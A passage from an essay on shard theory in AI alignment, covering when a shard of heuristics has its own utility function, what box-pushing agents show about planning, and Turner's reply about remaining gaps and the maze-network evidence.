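Here hᵢⱼ(c) is how strongly the context activates part j of shard i, and uᵢⱼ(a) is how far that part favours the action. The earlier conditions now apply within the shard. If its parts favour actions only for their outcomes, and their activations change only by a common factor, the shard has a utility function of its own. A juice shard could meet these conditions even though the whole agent doesn't. An account of how agents emerge would then have to go beyond the formula and explain why training stabilises the ratios of the activations within some groups of heuristics and not others.

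The box-pushing agents partly fill the gap between the two accounts, because their simple steps for extending and erasing routes together form a planner. But all the steps serve the same goal, so studying these agents can't show how planners with different goals come to negotiate.

Turner denied that he had ignored the question. He had discussed it in his essay on training an AI to want diamonds and in his exchange with Dai, but he agreed that a substantial gap remained. He said he had burned out before getting past the basics, partly because some readers insisted they already knew them but didn't seem to understand them. He also came to think that further theory mattered less than checking whether trained networks develop several shards that depend on the situation. He considers the maze network evidence that they do.
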